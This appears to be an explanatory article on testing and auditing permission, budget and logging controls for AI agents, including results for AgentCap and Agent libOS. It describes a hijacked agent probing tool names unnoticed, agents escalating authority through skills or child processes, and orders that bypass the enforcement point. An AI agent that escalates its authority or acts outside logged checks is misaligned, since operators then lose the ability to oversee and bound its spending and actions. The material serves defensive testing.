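The tests include a normal order because a system that refused everything would pass most of the other tests. After each of those tests, the operator should restore the original settings and repeat the normal order.

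AgentOS's sample code and PayPal's sample rule would each fail at least one of these tests. An early version of *Concordat* failed the last one.

Two orders sent at once won't always collide, so passing that test once proves little. The operator should repeat it several hundred times, with the program running on as many servers as it will use in practice. The operator should run the deletion test while the agent is in the middle of a task, since some systems keep old settings until the next session.

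The operator should also repeat the restart test with the program stopped at other points, such as just after it reserves the money. *Agent libOS* passed six crash tests of this kind, with a separate record of what reached the outside service. After each crash, the system restarted twice. The second restart had to leave the records unchanged, which would expose recovery code that sends an order or returns money every time it runs.

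These tests take little time once someone has written the scripts. The operator should run them again after changing the budget file, connecting a new server or updating any of the software involved.

### Reading the logs

Refusals are usually easy to find. The AgentOS audit log records `capability_denied` when an agent tries to use a tool it isn't allowed to use, and `quota_exceeded` when an agent has used too many tokens. In the sample quota entry, the agent has used 105,000 tokens against a limit of 100,000, so the refusal came after the agent had passed its limit.

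A missing limit is harder to notice. When the quota is 0, AgentOS's sample check allows the call and logs nothing. A search for refusals would find none, just as it would for an agent that never exceeded its quota. The enforcement point should therefore log approvals too, with the budget it used and the balance before and after. For a $10 refund with no budget, a correct entry and a failure might look like this:

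```
10:02  refund  $10.00  REFUSED  budget=missing
10:02  refund  $10.00  ALLOWED  budget=missing  left=unlimited
```

Products also record some kinds of refusal differently from others. In Claude Managed Agents, a refusal normally comes with an `evaluation` field that identifies the policy responsible. If the agent calls a tool that isn't enabled, the event is marked `deny` but lacks that field, so a search by policy would miss it. When a tool is missing, LlamaIndex returns a not-found message to the model and doesn't treat the request as a security event. An operator could easily overlook a hijacked agent that was trying out tool names.

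Logs can lose entries as well. PayPal's gateway held usage records in memory before sending them on, and lost some when the queue filled, a server shut down, or a user disconnected before the reply had finished. Sasidharan and colleagues moved the records to Envoy's access log, which includes refused and interrupted requests. Envoy then dropped the added details, such as the user and the cost, because nobody had configured it to accept them. Only a test of the complete system revealed the empty columns.

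For this reason, a test with no log entry shouldn't count as a pass. *Agent libOS* follows this rule in its own evaluation, where an unknown outcome makes the result invalid. The operator also needs a record from outside the system. If the ledger shows $430 of orders for the day but the supplier's invoices come to $490, the agent may have placed a $60 order without going through the enforcement point.

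### Checking the rules before deployment

A program can find some mistakes without making any calls. AgentCap includes a *policy analyzer*, which reads the permission rules and works out which permissions an agent can hold together. With *n* permissions there are

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs to check. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran it on a customer-service policy with eight permissions, which make 28 pairs. The rules prohibited six of the pairs and allowed the other 22. None of the allowed combinations gave an agent both sensitive data and a way to send it outside.

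The analyzer also found that no agent could use the permission to delete a customer, because two rules conflicted. The paper doesn't give the rules, but such conflicts are easy to create. For example, one rule might require an agent to have permission to read a customer's record before it can delete the customer, while another prohibits having both permissions. Each rule seems sensible by itself. Without the analyzer, the operator would probably discover the conflict when a legitimate deletion failed, and might loosen the wrong rule in a hurry.

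After fixing a similar conflict in a banking policy, the researchers analyzed its 11 permissions. Nine of the 55 possible pairs were prohibited, and the agent could obtain the permissions it needed for all six jobs the policy listed.

AgentCap turns a ban on holding three kinds of permission together into a ban on holding any two of them. An operator who wanted to prevent Willison's "lethal trifecta" would also stop the purchasing agent from reading a supplier's page and the company's records in the same session, even if it couldn't send anything. The operator would learn this from the analyzer only if they had listed price comparison as a job that needs both permissions.

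The analyzer compares the rules with one another, so it can't check whether they describe the tools correctly. If someone labels a tool that sends mail as read-only, the analyzer will accept the label.

An operator without AgentCap can write a short script to run similar checks on the budget file. The script should confirm that each tool belongs to exactly one toolset. For each open toolset, it should confirm that the budget is a finite number, that any parent exists, and that the budget can pay for at least one call. A $0.05 budget for $0.10 lookups is valid but allows no lookups. The script should also list every toolset without a budget, so that someone can confirm that each is meant to be closed.

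### What Agent libOS's perfect score means

*Agent libOS* reports no unauthorized effects (things the agent does to a resource, such as changing a file) in 119 cases and no false denials in 119. A script made the calls in the 33 test tasks, which included attempts to gain more authority by loading skills, creating tools or starting child processes. Zhang also ran the tasks on simpler systems and on versions with one protection removed.

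| Version | Unauthorized effects, out of all effects that took place | False denials, out of all permitted attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 0 of 119 | 0 of 119 |
| Tools with no added protection | 20 of 29 | 0 of 9 |
| Tools with a confirmation step | 20 of 64 | 0 of 44 |
| Without separate memory areas | 2 of 121 | 0 of 119 |
| Without limits on what child processes inherit | 1 of 120 | 0 of 119 |
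| Without approval at the point of access | 0 of 118 | 0 of 118 |

The two figures of 119 count the same effects. Every effect that took place was permitted, and every permitted attempt with a known result succeeded. The attempts that Agent libOS blocked don't appear in either total, so 119 isn't the number of attacks it resisted. The totals also vary between versions, which makes the percentages hard to compare. The number of unauthorized effects is more informative. The unprotected tools allowed 20, and the full system allowed none.

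The zeros aren't general error rates, because Zhang chose the tasks and wrote down in advance which effects were allowed. Tasks with many file changes also count more than tasks with one. If the 119 effects were a random sample of independent cases, seeing no errors would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 2.5%. They aren't a random sample, so that figure doesn't apply to other agents.

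In the last row, removing approval at the point of access let through no unauthorized effects, so these tasks provide no evidence that the approval step prevents them. The step may matter in cases the tasks didn't include.

Zhang also tested the system with a real model on four kinds of work: maintaining code, handling a refund in a browser, research and data analysis. All 12 runs were safe and completed their tasks. But they used one model in one configuration, and 12 successes in 12 independent runs would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 22%.
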